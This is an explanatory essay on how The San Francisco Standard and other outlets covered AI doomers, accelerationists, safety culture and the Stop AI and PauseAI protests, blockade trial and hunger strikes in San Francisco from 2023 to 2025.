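# The San Francisco Standard's coverage of AI doomers, accelerationists and safety culture, 2023 to 2025

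## The outlet and the people it covered

The San Francisco Standard is an online news outlet, founded in 2021, that covers San Francisco and the Bay Area. Most of its money has come from Michael Moritz, a billionaire venture capitalist and former journalist. Between 2023 and 2025, San Francisco was home to leading AI companies and to many of the people who feared or supported their work. Journalists often sorted those people into "AI doomers", an often mocking name for people who think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity, and accelerationists, who want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. They disagreed partly over safety culture, meaning how seriously the people inside an AI company treat the risks of their work, in habits as well as rules.

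A local newsroom covers the dispute over AI as several kinds of story. It is a neighbourhood story when AI founders fill the houses of "Cerebral Valley" or accelerationists throw a party, a protest story when the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI demonstrate, and a crime story in the case of the Zizians. The press uses that name for a loose group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, some of whom face charges that include killings. The Standard also covered City Hall, restaurants and a great deal of baseball.

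### From Here/Say Media to The Standard

The San Francisco Standard started in January 2021 as Here/Say Media, a project of the nonprofit Civic Action Labs. The nonprofit's only other project was TogetherSF, a volunteer network that later became a political pressure group. Kanishka Cheng, a former City Hall aide, and Griffin Gaffney, who had worked mostly for tech companies, founded both.

Civic Action Labs was a 501(c)(4), a tax status that permits political lobbying and does not require a group to name its donors. Here/Say declined to name them. None of the journalism experts interviewed for Mission Local's *Who is funding Here/Say Media* (2021) could think of a reputable nonprofit newsroom with that status. Cheng replied that the donors took no part in daily operations and might not want publicity yet, and that the founders wanted the work to "stand on its own for a little while". Ed Wasserman,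 a former dean of Berkeley's journalism school, argued that if the founders believed the names would change how readers judged the reporting, readers had all the more reason to see them. Sue Cross of the Institute for Nonprofit News said that keeping reporters ignorant of donors can protect them from conflicts of interest. Here/Say's reporters knew the names, however, and Cross thought this strengthened the public's claim to know them too.

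The secrecy lasted about two months. On 9 March 2021 Here/Say added a line to its website naming Crankstart, the family foundation of Moritz and his wife, the novelist Harriet Heyman, as a funder. According to *How a $25 million donation to help students got ensnared in politics*, an article Vox's Recode published that month, it did so then because the city was due to announce the next day that TogetherSF would help run a summer programme for schoolchildren with Crankstart's money. Cheng said the founders expected more attention and "wanted to be more transparent". In August the outlet became a for-profit company with $10 million from Moritz and Heyman, and in November it took its present name.

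Jonathan Weber resigned as editor-in-chief in October 2022 over differences with Gaffney, the chief executive, according to Underscore SF's *The (Belated) Weekend Catch-Up*. Julie Makinen took over in March 2023 and left in April 2024 to care for her parents. Mission Local's *San Francisco Standard says goodbye to editor in chief* (2024) reported that two recent hires then ran the newsroom temporarily: Jon Steinberg, who had spent years at the technology outlet The Information, and Jeff Bercovici, a former business editor at the Los Angeles Times. Kevin Delaney, a co-founder of the business site Quartz, became editor-in-chief in June 2025. The AI coverage of 2023 to 2025 had at least three sets of editors, and any change in how it was written may be due as much to the changes of editor as to events in AI.

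Delaney joined the Standard when it bought Charter, the company he ran. According to TheWrap's *San Francisco Standard Buys Charter*, Charter had ten people and published research and journalism on the future of work, with AI among its main topics; the Standard had about 60 employees, and neither side disclosed the price. Roush (2025), in *SF Standard buying Charter; Delaney to be EIC*, reported that the plan was to combine Charter's reporting and events with the Standard's work on technology and on how AI is changing jobs. The Standard's announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *'The San Francisco Standard' Takes Over 'Charter'*, presented the deal as a bet that San Francisco "shapes the way the world works". Delaney kept hiring for the beat in 2026, adding a senior reporter for AI and Big Tech (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires O’Donovan to cover tech*) and, a month later, a technology editor,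 Heather Kelly (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires Kelly as tech editor*). Both had worked for The Washington Post in San Francisco.

### A technology investor's news site

Moritz worked at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital from 1986 to 2023 and made early bets on Google, PayPal and YouTube. Someone with that career has friends, rivals and investments throughout the industry that the Standard's technology reporters cover. He is also one of the city's largest political donors, and most of the published criticism concerns his politics.

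Tim Redmond made the basic criticism of the Standard in 48 Hills' *Democrats like me are sick of billionaires getting their way* (2023), after Moritz had written an opinion piece blaming a small group of political insiders for the city's decline. Redmond granted that the Standard had hired some good reporters and paid them relatively well, but thought it "unlikely to run a lot of stories challenging that agenda". David Talbot, who had advised Moritz before the launch, reached much the same view in *The Billionaires’ Crying Game*. Underscore SF looked at the site's finances and found no digital advertising and little other visible income, so the site depended on Moritz's continued payments.

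All three critics base their arguments on who funds the Standard. None of them points to an article that Moritz had changed, and two wrote for rival publications, of which San Francisco has many. KQED's *Extra! Extra! A Fresh Local News Outlet Arrives With a Howl* cites a New York Times count of 27 news outlets for 800,000 people. Still, the critics' point about the Standard's dependence on Moritz has held up. He told Mission Local in the autumn of 2024 that he would go on funding it for at least "five or six years", though by mid-2025 it had also begun charging readers $9 a month.

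According to the same Mission Local profile, Moritz told staff at all-hands meetings that his own activities were fair game, and employees said they had never felt their independence "directly circumscribed". The Standard's coverage of TogetherSF, a group Moritz backed, supports them. In late 2023 the group submitted a ballot measure meant to weaken the city's Board of Supervisors, but drafted it so badly that it would have strengthened the board instead, and the Standard covered the blunder thoroughly. The outlet looked less independent in October 2024, when Crankstart, Moritz's foundation, gave it exclusive access to a critical report on homelessness weeks before a mayoral election. Moritz hoped his preferred candidate would take up the report. Mission Local thought this could have been an ordinary exclusive or the foundation giving Moritz's news site a story to help his candidate.

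The Standard's treatment of technology came into dispute in August 2024, when its reporter Emily Shugerman profiled Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and his wife Felicia, who had given to Democrats for decades but now backed Donald Trump. Before the article appeared, Horowitz accused Moritz, the Standard's owner, of having his paper "fabricate hit pieces on his business rival, me". Martin Peers dismissed the accusation in The Information's *Horowitz Promotes San Francisco Standard*, joking that the outburst was free advertising. The Nerd Reich's *MAGA Ben Horowitz melts down at SF Standard profile*, written by a critic of the tech right, said the profile complicated the common complaint that the Standard favours tech. It does to some extent, but a tough article about the owner's competitor is weak evidence that reporters could be equally tough on his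 friends.

The most specific complaint about what happened next comes from a former Standard columnist. In *Back to Basics*, Paul Bradley Carr (2024) explained why he had given up his semi-regular column that September. Editors had killed a column about billionaires' midlife crises that mentioned Horowitz. They had turned down another, about the attempt by Moritz, Marc Andreessen and others to build a new city, because the publication had to pick its battles. Carr felt that the Standard had become "gun-shy" about tech billionaires, and observed that it had not run one opinion piece critical of big tech or a tech founder since the Horowitz row. Its main front-page story at the time was a light "bare all" interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

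Carr's criticism deserves some weight because he also praised the Standard's editors, said it paid very well, and said nobody had told him to leave Moritz alone. But the silence he noticed had lasted only weeks, and columnists lose arguments with editors for many reasons. He complained mainly about opinion pieces. He saw nothing inherently wrong with soft features on famous technologists, but he objected to the lack of tougher coverage alongside them.

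If there was a chill, it does not show in the roughly seventy headlines that The San Francisco Standard (2025) published between 9 and 17 June, nine months later. One story reported that tech billionaires were funding police drones while lobbying against Chinese competitors. In another, current and former staff of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, described its history of taking up progressive causes and dropping them. Three items mentioned AI in the headline or summary: a story about a "startup bro" who wanted federal land for an "AI utopia", one about police officers who used AI to write reports, and an opinion piece with advice for graduates from the investor Reid Hoffman. No headline addressed the fear that AI might end humanity.

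None of this shows that Moritz shaped an AI story. If his ownership did affect the AI coverage, the more likely effect is caution in covering particular rich people. Nobody in this dispute accused the Standard of leaning towards doomers or accelerationists, so any such lean would need another explanation.

### Rationalists, effective altruists, doomers and accelerationists

Rationalists study how to reason better. They try to put numbers on their uncertainty, look for their own biases and change their minds when the evidence calls for it. They do much of this on the forum LessWrong and in the Bay Area, where one gathering place is Lighthaven, a gated complex in a former hotel in Berkeley. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) called Lighthaven a temple and described the Rationalists as a community focused on the risks of AI, but many members would say that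 they set out to think clearly first, and that this led a lot of them to worry about AI.

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to global health or work against factory farming. Others put AI risk first because they think preventing a catastrophe that could kill everyone is worth a great deal, even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

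The people others call doomers expect that machines much smarter than people would be very hard to control, and think that nobody yet knows how to give such machines the goals their makers intend. NPR reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that time is running out to stop such an AI. Many who share the worry dislike the name and say they work on AI safety.

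Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. They expect enormous benefits from AI, such as the end of disease, and consider delay harmful in itself. They also think the case for doom rests on speculation about machines that do not exist. They believe people make a technology safe by building it and learning from what goes wrong. *Tech Strikes Back*, an article in The New Atlantis, contrasts this stance with the precaution of the AI safety field and notes that the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism.

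Rationalists, effective altruists and doomers have a common history. Landau-Taylor (2025) writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the fear of extinction through AI took its present form largely inside the first two movements. Landau-Taylor is a critic who holds that the campaign to slow AI has so far only sped it up. But rationalism is a practice, effective altruism is a way of choosing what to work on, and what doomers share is a forecast. A person can accept that forecast without having read LessWrong, and an effective altruist can spend a career fighting malaria instead of working on AI.

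They also disagree about what delay is for. Landau-Taylor thought the aim was to give institutions time to improve. A LessWrong commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected that most people who talk about delay want time for technical work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), because technical progress accumulates. The commenter doubted that even a century of such work would be enough.

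### Three checks on a frame

A frame is the way a report defines its subject through the labels it uses, the people it quotes and what it leaves out, each of which a reader can check.

The label "doomer" can describe a forecast, but it is also used to attack people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump had applied it to the whole AI safety community, although some of the community's newer allies did not share its most extreme fears. A reporter who uses the word without comment repeats some of that hostility. "Startup bro" expresses similar hostility toward the other side.

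A reporter's choice of whom to quote determines which side gets to describe the other. Dodds opened *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* with champions of progress in one corner and "the forces of doom and despair" in the other, then told readers that this was the accelerationists' own recruitment pitch. Without that attribution, the article would have presented one side's account of the fight as a neutral description.

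Omissions are harder to catch, and dividing people into two camps makes them more likely. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* attributed Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 to what appeared to be a debate between doomers and accelerationists. That explanation leaves little room for ordinary disputes about trust and power. The chief executive of Anthropic fits neither camp, since he signed a public statement in 2023 on the "risk of extinction from AI" and runs a company that builds AI. The division also leaves out people who object to present uses of AI, such as in police reports.

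For the Standard's own AI articles named so far, the evidence stops short of full texts. The Altman interview is known through Carr's description, and the June 2025 items through their headlines and one-sentence summaries. That is enough to check labels. It says little about sources or omissions: the summary of the police story mentions only critics of the software, and the article beneath it may well have quoted the police at length.

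## Features on the AI scene and life in the laboratories

### How "Cerebral Valley" got its name

On 9 January 2023 Amber Yang, an early-stage investor at the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, posted on Twitter that San Franciscans had begun to call Hayes Valley, a small neighbourhood near the city centre, "Cerebral Valley" because of all the AI groups and hacker houses there. Hacker houses are shared homes where founders and engineers live and work together. Yang added that AI startups seemed to need people in the same room, and "if you're not in sf, you're at a disadvantage". The nickname had caught on by the time Fortune published Morris's *Silicon Valley is old news* (2023) three weeks later. The article reported that Yang had since hinted the name was partly a joke.

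Three writers cite different details from the Standard's coverage of the craze. Morris cited a figure of more than $6.75 billion in funding for AI companies. In Noahpinion's *AI Techies!*, the economics blogger Noah Smith credited the Standard's reporter Liz Lindqwister with an article "politely pointing out" that the hacker houses were in nearby Alamo Square and the Lower Haight, outside Hayes Valley proper. The New Yorker, in a 2024 feature about people who fear AI, wrote that the Standard had used the nickname "semi-ironically". All three details may come from a single article, which is the simpler explanation because none of the writers mentions two. But Smith wrote only that Lindqwister's piece came after Yang's post, so the Standard could have published an earlier report.

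The funding figure became unclear when Fortune repeated it. Morris wrote that AI companies had received the money "so far" but gave no period or place, so a reader cannot tell whether it covers one city or the whole country, or one year or ten. Morris also reported that the median home in Hayes Valley sold for 10% less than a year earlier, so the investment had not yet pushed up house prices there.

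Lindqwister's correction is good local reporting, though the nickname was not entirely wrong. Mission Local found that The Commons, a popular meeting place for AI enthusiasts in the heart of Hayes Valley, hosted hackathons, study nights on large language models and talks on the philosophy of AI. But the houses were scattered. One founder in Mission Local's *For the city's new AI founders, it's all work and little play* (2023) had two small ones in SoMa, south of downtown, and another between the Mission and Dogpatch.

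The New Yorker called the Standard's use of the name semi-ironic, but then used it twice as an ordinary place name, once for the address of a podcaster's group house. The name had started in a half-serious post little more than a year earlier.

The Standard kept writing about where AI people live. A later feature, *Founders are increasingly leasing multimillion-dollar mansions in San Francisco's wealthy neighborhoods*, opens with Zach Dive, who had finished the startup accelerator Y Combinator and needed a first office. Property is a natural way for a city newsroom to cover a boom, because rents and addresses matter to readers who have no opinion about superintelligence. It also means the paper can feature a founder without asking what he thinks AI will do to the world.

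### The party at 1015 Folsom

In November 2023, leaders of the accelerationist movement hosted about 300 people at 1015 Folsom, a San Francisco nightclub. They named the party "Keep AI Open" and decorated the room with the slogan "Accelerate or Die". The star was the musician Grimes. Before playing her set, she told the crowd, "I disagree with the sentiment of this party," and said people needed to find ways to be safer about AI.

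The Standard reported Grimes's words, and Stereogum's *Grimes DJs Event For Looser AI Regulations* repeated them for music fans, crediting the Standard. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google researcher who posts as Based Beff Jezos, hosted the event with others in the accelerationist movement, but Stereogum called it "the OpenAI event". A reader who took that literally would have thought OpenAI was on the accelerationists' side.

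*The Automation Race*, in the Indian newspaper DT Next, presented the party as the movement's public debut and described a "mostly young, mostly male crowd". It introduced Grimes as someone better known in tech circles as Elon Musk's ex, an odd label for the one person on stage who publicly disagreed with the hosts. It also mentioned an AI startup handing out fliers, so at least one company was there to find customers.

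The New Yorker printed the same two sentences from Grimes four months later. Its account is the most useful comparison with the Standard's because it gives a history that makes the quotation look less like a celebrity defying her hosts and more like a quarrel among acquaintances. Earlier in 2023 Benjamin Hampikian, who considers himself a co-founder of effective accelerationism, had pitched Grimes a business idea. She offered to fly him to San Francisco, and Verdon soon joined the project. Hampikian later called one of the movement's favourite memes dumb, and Verdon blocked him.

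The New Yorker also used the moment differently. Its writer followed her remark with a dance beat and a happy crowd, which makes her objection a joke about how little anyone cared. The Standard treated the objection as the news, and its quotation gave readers early evidence that the people in the room did not all agree. The New Yorker had months to find out why, but still presented the night mainly as comedy.

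### Dinner parties and Lighthaven

The most widely read portraits of rationalists and effective altruists came from New York publications. The New Yorker centered its feature on Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies whether AI will destroy the world. Grace gives dinner parties in West Berkeley where guests ask each other for their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone. One guest put his well above 80%. Grace would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%.

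Grace is a poor example of a "doomer", the magazine's word for these people. She once wrote a blog post of more than ten thousand words on whether to slow AI down and concluded that she could go either way. Her guests disputed whether intelligence is dangerous in itself. The writer quotes them at length, and a careful reader will trust the quotations over the label they contradict.

The New York Times relied more on an outsider for its description. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist who has studied both movements, told the paper that they had built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem" to spread their ideology. A movement with money and influence deserves scrutiny. But "ideology" is a critic's word for what members would call an argument about risk, and a reporter who starts from it will notice the movement's religious trappings more easily than its reasons.

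People in the AI scene have noticed the conventions of these features. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 434*, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander announced a parody called "Every Magazine Piece On The SF AI Scene". It begins on a chilly day in a "group house", which the narrator explains is "a house where multiple people live in the same house". The parody mocks reporters who treat ordinary flat-sharing as anthropology. The criticism applies to The New Yorker's feature, which opens with the air purifiers and stored food in Grace's apartment, and to much of the writing on hacker houses. Such details are easy to collect and pleasant to read, but readers learn very little from them about whether the people in the house are right.

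### Safety culture at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety culture is harder for reporters to observe than the parties and dinners they can attend, because it consists largely of what employees do inside the company when a worry conflicts with a deadline. The Standard's 2024 "bare all" interview with Sam Altman, which its former columnist Paul Bradley Carr thought too light, shows one limit of access. A chief executive can tell a reporter what he wants people to believe about his company, but he is a weak source on whether his staff feel free to object.

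Altman's brief removal in November 2023 gave reporters a rare look inside OpenAI, and they explained it differently. The New York Times wrote that board members with ties to rationalism and effective altruism had said they could not trust him to build AI for humanity's benefit. Someone familiar with the board's thinking told The New Yorker that the problem was governing the chief executive, and that no immediate existential danger had prompted the decision. Both accounts may be true, since a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word cannot oversee safety. But the Times's version suggests a doomer coup, while the problem described by The New Yorker's source could arise at any company.

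In 2023 Anthropic published a scale of AI safety levels and promised to stop building any model that outstripped its containment measures. Outsiders can compare that promise with what the company later does. They can learn less from it about the company's habits, such as how managers treat an engineer who thinks a model has outstripped those measures.

Evidence about habits tends to be anecdotal. The physicist Michael Nielsen told an audience in San Francisco about a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Nielsen asked how anyone who believed that could go on building AI. The person replied, "In the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car." The story is secondhand and the company unnamed, so it isn't evidence against any particular laboratory. Still, it describes a kind of employee that neither doomers nor accelerationists have a name for,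 and a feature about working life in the laboratories would benefit from interviewing a few more of them on the record.

### A "startup bro" and a guest columnist

The San Francisco Standard published two items a day apart in June 2025 that show how differently it handled news and opinion about AI. On 16 June it reported that James Ingallinera wanted President Trump to give him control of Alameda Point, on the east side of the bay, for an "AI utopia". In the headline, it called him a "startup bro" with "a modest proposal", a phrase that recalls Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children. The newsroom is responsible for this wording, which encourages readers to laugh at the plan before they learn what is in it.

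The day before, the Standard had run "Move fast and make things", by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI. It marked the piece "Opinion" in the headline and filed it in a separate section of the site, so the argument and its optimism should be attributed to Hoffman, not the newsroom. But editors usually write the one-sentence summary, which offered advice for graduates entering "a workforce ruled by AI". That phrase states a contested forecast as fact, and in a news story an editor would want it attributed to a source.

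The Standard labelled three pieces as opinion in those nine days, and Hoffman's was the only one about AI. The others dealt with business taxes and homelessness. Carr had complained the previous autumn that the opinion pages no longer criticised the tech industry. A column by a technology investor doesn't answer that complaint, but one column is too small a sample to prove it. The Standard mocked one founder and gave a much richer one space to address young people, so it is hard to say from these two items whether it was for or against AI enthusiasts. Fame and status may explain the difference in treatment better than any position on AI.

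### Do two camps describe the scene?

Some people in San Francisco did divide into two camps. Accelerationists put a fast-forward symbol beside their names online, while people who wanted to slow AI down used a stop or pause button. The investor Marc Andreessen added "E/acc" and a p(doom) of zero to his profile. The New Atlantis observed that effective accelerationism was clearer about what it opposed than what it supported, and named AI safety among the movement's chief adversaries. A reporter would have trouble explaining the party at 1015 Folsom without mentioning both camps.

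The division also matters for policy, because a law either slows the most powerful systems or does not, and legislators have to vote for or against it. Someone who builds advanced AI while privately worrying about it has, in practice, chosen to go ahead. On this view, the mixed feelings of people in the middle are interesting but irrelevant to the policy question.

That is a good defence of asking people what they would do, but a weaker one of the usual labels. A "doomer" makes a forecast and an "accelerationist" favours a policy, so one person can be both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had put his p(doom) at around 20% and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both run companies that build AI. Their estimates deserve little weight as measurements, since the computer scientist Geoffrey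 Hinton, who has offered his own, calls such figures gut feelings. But they are enough to show that fear of AI does not reliably stop people from building it.

People also change sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known doomer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of advanced AI, but turned against the idea after he tried to work out whether it would be safe. The young AI workers whom Noah Smith described in Noahpinion held both outlooks at once. They expected the boom to supercharge the economy and AI to take over most jobs, but they also worried about malign machines. Smith suspected that all these beliefs served to make people feel that their work was important.

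People who worry about AI also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what their field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more of them opposed such views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people can't represent the whole field, but their disagreement is reason enough for a reporter to hesitate before asking one doomer to speak for the rest.

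A rough count suggests that most people in the scene were not active in either camp. The New Yorker estimated that a few hundred people were working full time to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the accelerationists' big night drew about 300. Smith guessed that the young AI crowd in and around San Francisco numbered perhaps a few thousand. The figures are not directly comparable because they cover different groups, and some of the few hundred lived elsewhere. Some people outside both camps were more concerned with whether their startups would succeed. One founder told Mission Local that work left him little time with his wife and two-year-old daughter, and that if the boom fizzled he could always "create another company". Another, in his forties, spent most of his time in a rented office near Chinatown, perfecting his product.

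Gasda (2025), in an opinion piece for UnHerd, saw rationalists and accelerationists as one Bay Area culture and compared it to the Shakers, a 19th-century sect that also expected the end times. The comparison captures how much the two sides have in common, above all the conviction that AI matters more than anything else, but it obscures a real disagreement, since they want different laws. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, instead described many factions. Her approach fits the evidence better, though it is harder to summarize.

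The two-camp story is least fair to people who object to what AI does now. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, told The New Yorker that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom", and that the billionaires who build the systems also fund the fear of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Her remark takes up two sentences in a very long article about the two camps.

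A local newsroom has an advantage in covering AI's present harms, because they turn up on its ordinary beats and people can judge them without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The summary of The San Francisco Standard's June 2025 story about AI-written police reports gave the critics' case that the technology was untested, would not speed up police work and could lead to abuses of power. Within a week the Standard also reported on a citizen's map of the areas where Waymo's driverless taxis would not go after large protests, and described a slightly nauseating ride in a rival's vehicle.

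The dispute over jobs also clearly falls outside the split between doomers and accelerationists. In 2025 the Standard profiled Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, whose startup, Artisan, advertised with the slogan "Stop hiring humans". He was delighted with the attention. "Everyone knows us," he said. Certain Sound's *Silicon Valley Hates You* later used the passage to open an attack on the industry's contempt for human work, a complaint that has nothing to do with extinction.

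## News of protests, arrests and trials

### Why PauseAI and Stop AI separated

Fear of extinction led people to protest outside San Francisco's AI companies, mostly with the groups PauseAI and Stop AI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI seeks a halt to "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most powerful new systems. Holly Elmore, who lives in Berkeley, heads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Both organisations want the halt to last at least until someone knows how to build such systems safely.

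Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Kirchner's reason was that nobody can prove that a system smarter than people will "stay safe forever". That would make a pause to look for the proof pointless, though if he is wrong, a permanent ban would give up the technology's benefits for nothing. An early Stop AI proposal, since deleted, would have capped neural networks at 10^25 FLOPS, a measure of computation, and sent violators to prison for life. Developers had already trained dozens of models beyond that level, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of AI doomers.

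The two groups agree on why they split. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," explaining that Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to break the law. In UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter says he and Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI prohibits. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign a commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law. It does not allow signs that show blood, and at each protest one volunteer checks that nobody is blocking the pavement.

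Reichstadter said that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world", and he had a point, since a protest at which one volunteer guards the pavement rarely makes the news. Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a count in The Register that Weiss-Blatt cites, but it accounted for nearly all the arrests and court dates in this story.

### The blockade of 22 February 2025

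Stop AI (2025) advertised a "legal protest" at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, from 2 to 4 p.m. on a Saturday. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that the group had also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. The event page lists 75 people as having gone, but that number counts registrations, so the crowd may have been smaller or larger.

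Reichstadter locked the handles of the front doors together with a steel chain, and he and other protesters sat down in front of the doors. OpenAI called 911. The police told them they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain.

KTVU, crediting the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing. Techdirt names the three people in the police van, who included Reichstadter but not Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury later convicted over the same protest. The most likely explanation is in the San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, which says that police "cited" the protesters. Officers may have given Kaufmyn a citation on the spot and taken only three people away.

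The protesters demanded that OpenAI shut down and that the government ban AGI permanently. They also wanted an inquiry into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company in The New York Times of using copyrighted material unlawfully. Stop AI told prospective marchers that someone had "killed" Balaji, but San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. The claim did not help the group, which was also asking the public to trust its judgement on the much harder question of AGI.

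KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, published that December, gives the fullest account of the protesters' reasoning. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to life. Necessity is a legal defence for someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and asked what anyone who believed that would do.

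Her question is fair, but most of the argument rests on the dates. The group often cites Geoffrey Hinton's figure of a 20% chance that AI could wipe people out, but that figure has no three-year deadline. The passer-by also expects to get the child out, whereas the chain can hardly have delayed any research, because OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday. The chain makes more sense as a way to get the argument heard.

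KQED quoted three of the protesters at length but nobody who disagreed with them about AI. It asked OpenAI for comment and got no response, and a lawyer for Sam Altman declined to comment. The district attorney's release describes the padlock, including its brand, but does not give the protesters' reasons for the blockade. None of these outlets cites a Standard report on the blockade, but the Standard may still have covered it.

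### A subpoena on stage, then a verdict

On 3 November 2025 a man jumped onto the stage of the Sydney Goldstein Theater, where Altman was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and said he had a subpoena for Altman. Stop AI claimed responsibility. The next day the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, confirmed that the man worked for it, according to the SFGATE article *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025).

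Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* prematurely reported that the subpoena meant Altman would have to testify. His lawyers asked the court to throw it out, and on 21 November a judge left the decision to the trial judge.

The Standard also covered critics of AI companies who had not broken any law. OpenAI, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Standard reporter Emily Shugerman told the story from Calvin's side, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin remembered thinking, "Wow, they're really doing this."

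Techdirt gives 20 October 2025 as the first day of the trial, but KQED reported in December that the court had just postponed the start from that week to 29 January. The trial began in 2026, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She was 68 and had taught computer science at City College for more than 40 years.

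Stop AI had promised that "a jury of normal people" would for the first time consider the threat of extinction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and prominent voice on AI risk, testified as an expert witness, but the jurors had to decide four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. They convicted Kaufmyn on all four, which does not mean they rejected Russell's testimony.

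District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called the verdict a rejection of the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Chained doors can trap people in a fire, and PauseAI US itself objected to blocking exits, but the release does not identify anyone the protest endangered.

In June 2026 a judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She also had to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that, according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, the judge dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues". The district attorney's release, which came out before the sentencing, did not include this detail.

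Kaufmyn entered jail in August, and International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. But Reichstadter had already been held without bond in the same county jail in December 2025, for allegedly defying a court order to keep away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn may be the first to serve a sentence for such a protest. In a jail recording broadcast by Democracy Now!, she claimed that the people she opposes expect "to be uploaded and made immortal". This claim is a guess about their motives and a weaker argument than the one she made before the trial.

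### The Standard at the hunger strike

The Standard covered the protesters' case at greatest length in September 2025, between the blockade and the subpoena. Reichstadter had stopped eating on 1 September and was sitting outside Anthropic's offices on Howard Street, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. George Kelly and Ezra Wallach visited him for *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025). They listened to his video call with Denys Sheremet, who was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter told Sheremet how Abraham bargained with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

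The word "doomer" does not appear in the article. Kelly and Wallach describe the strikers as men "with deep concerns" about a threat to human existence, and they list Reichstadter's three demands. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development, to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. The reporters note that Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which shows readers that others shared the strikers' premise. They also quote Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist whose worries included jobs, privacy and the energy that data centres use, an unusually clear example of one person holding both kinds of objection.

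The headline described the strikers as calling for "an end to AI", which is less careful than the article's text. Michaël Trazzi, who began the London strike and gave it up after a fainting episode, asked DeepMind to halt development only if other companies did the same. The condition matters because laboratories usually answer such demands by pointing out that a company that stops alone falls behind. The reporters attributed the same conditional request to Reichstadter, although the post they quoted from him called on Anthropic to stop "immediately".

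Apart from a line from the 2023 statement, all the direct quotations come from the strikers and their supporters. Anthropic, which had not responded publicly, gets one sentence about its emphasis on safety research, and no outside expert assesses the danger. The article also omits Stop AI and the criminal charges Reichstadter faced over the OpenAI protests. Omitting the group may have been correct, since Stop AI later said it had removed him during 2025. The charges were worth mentioning because readers would have learned that he had already tried blocking an AI company's doors, and including them need not have made him look worse.

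### The lockdown at OpenAI

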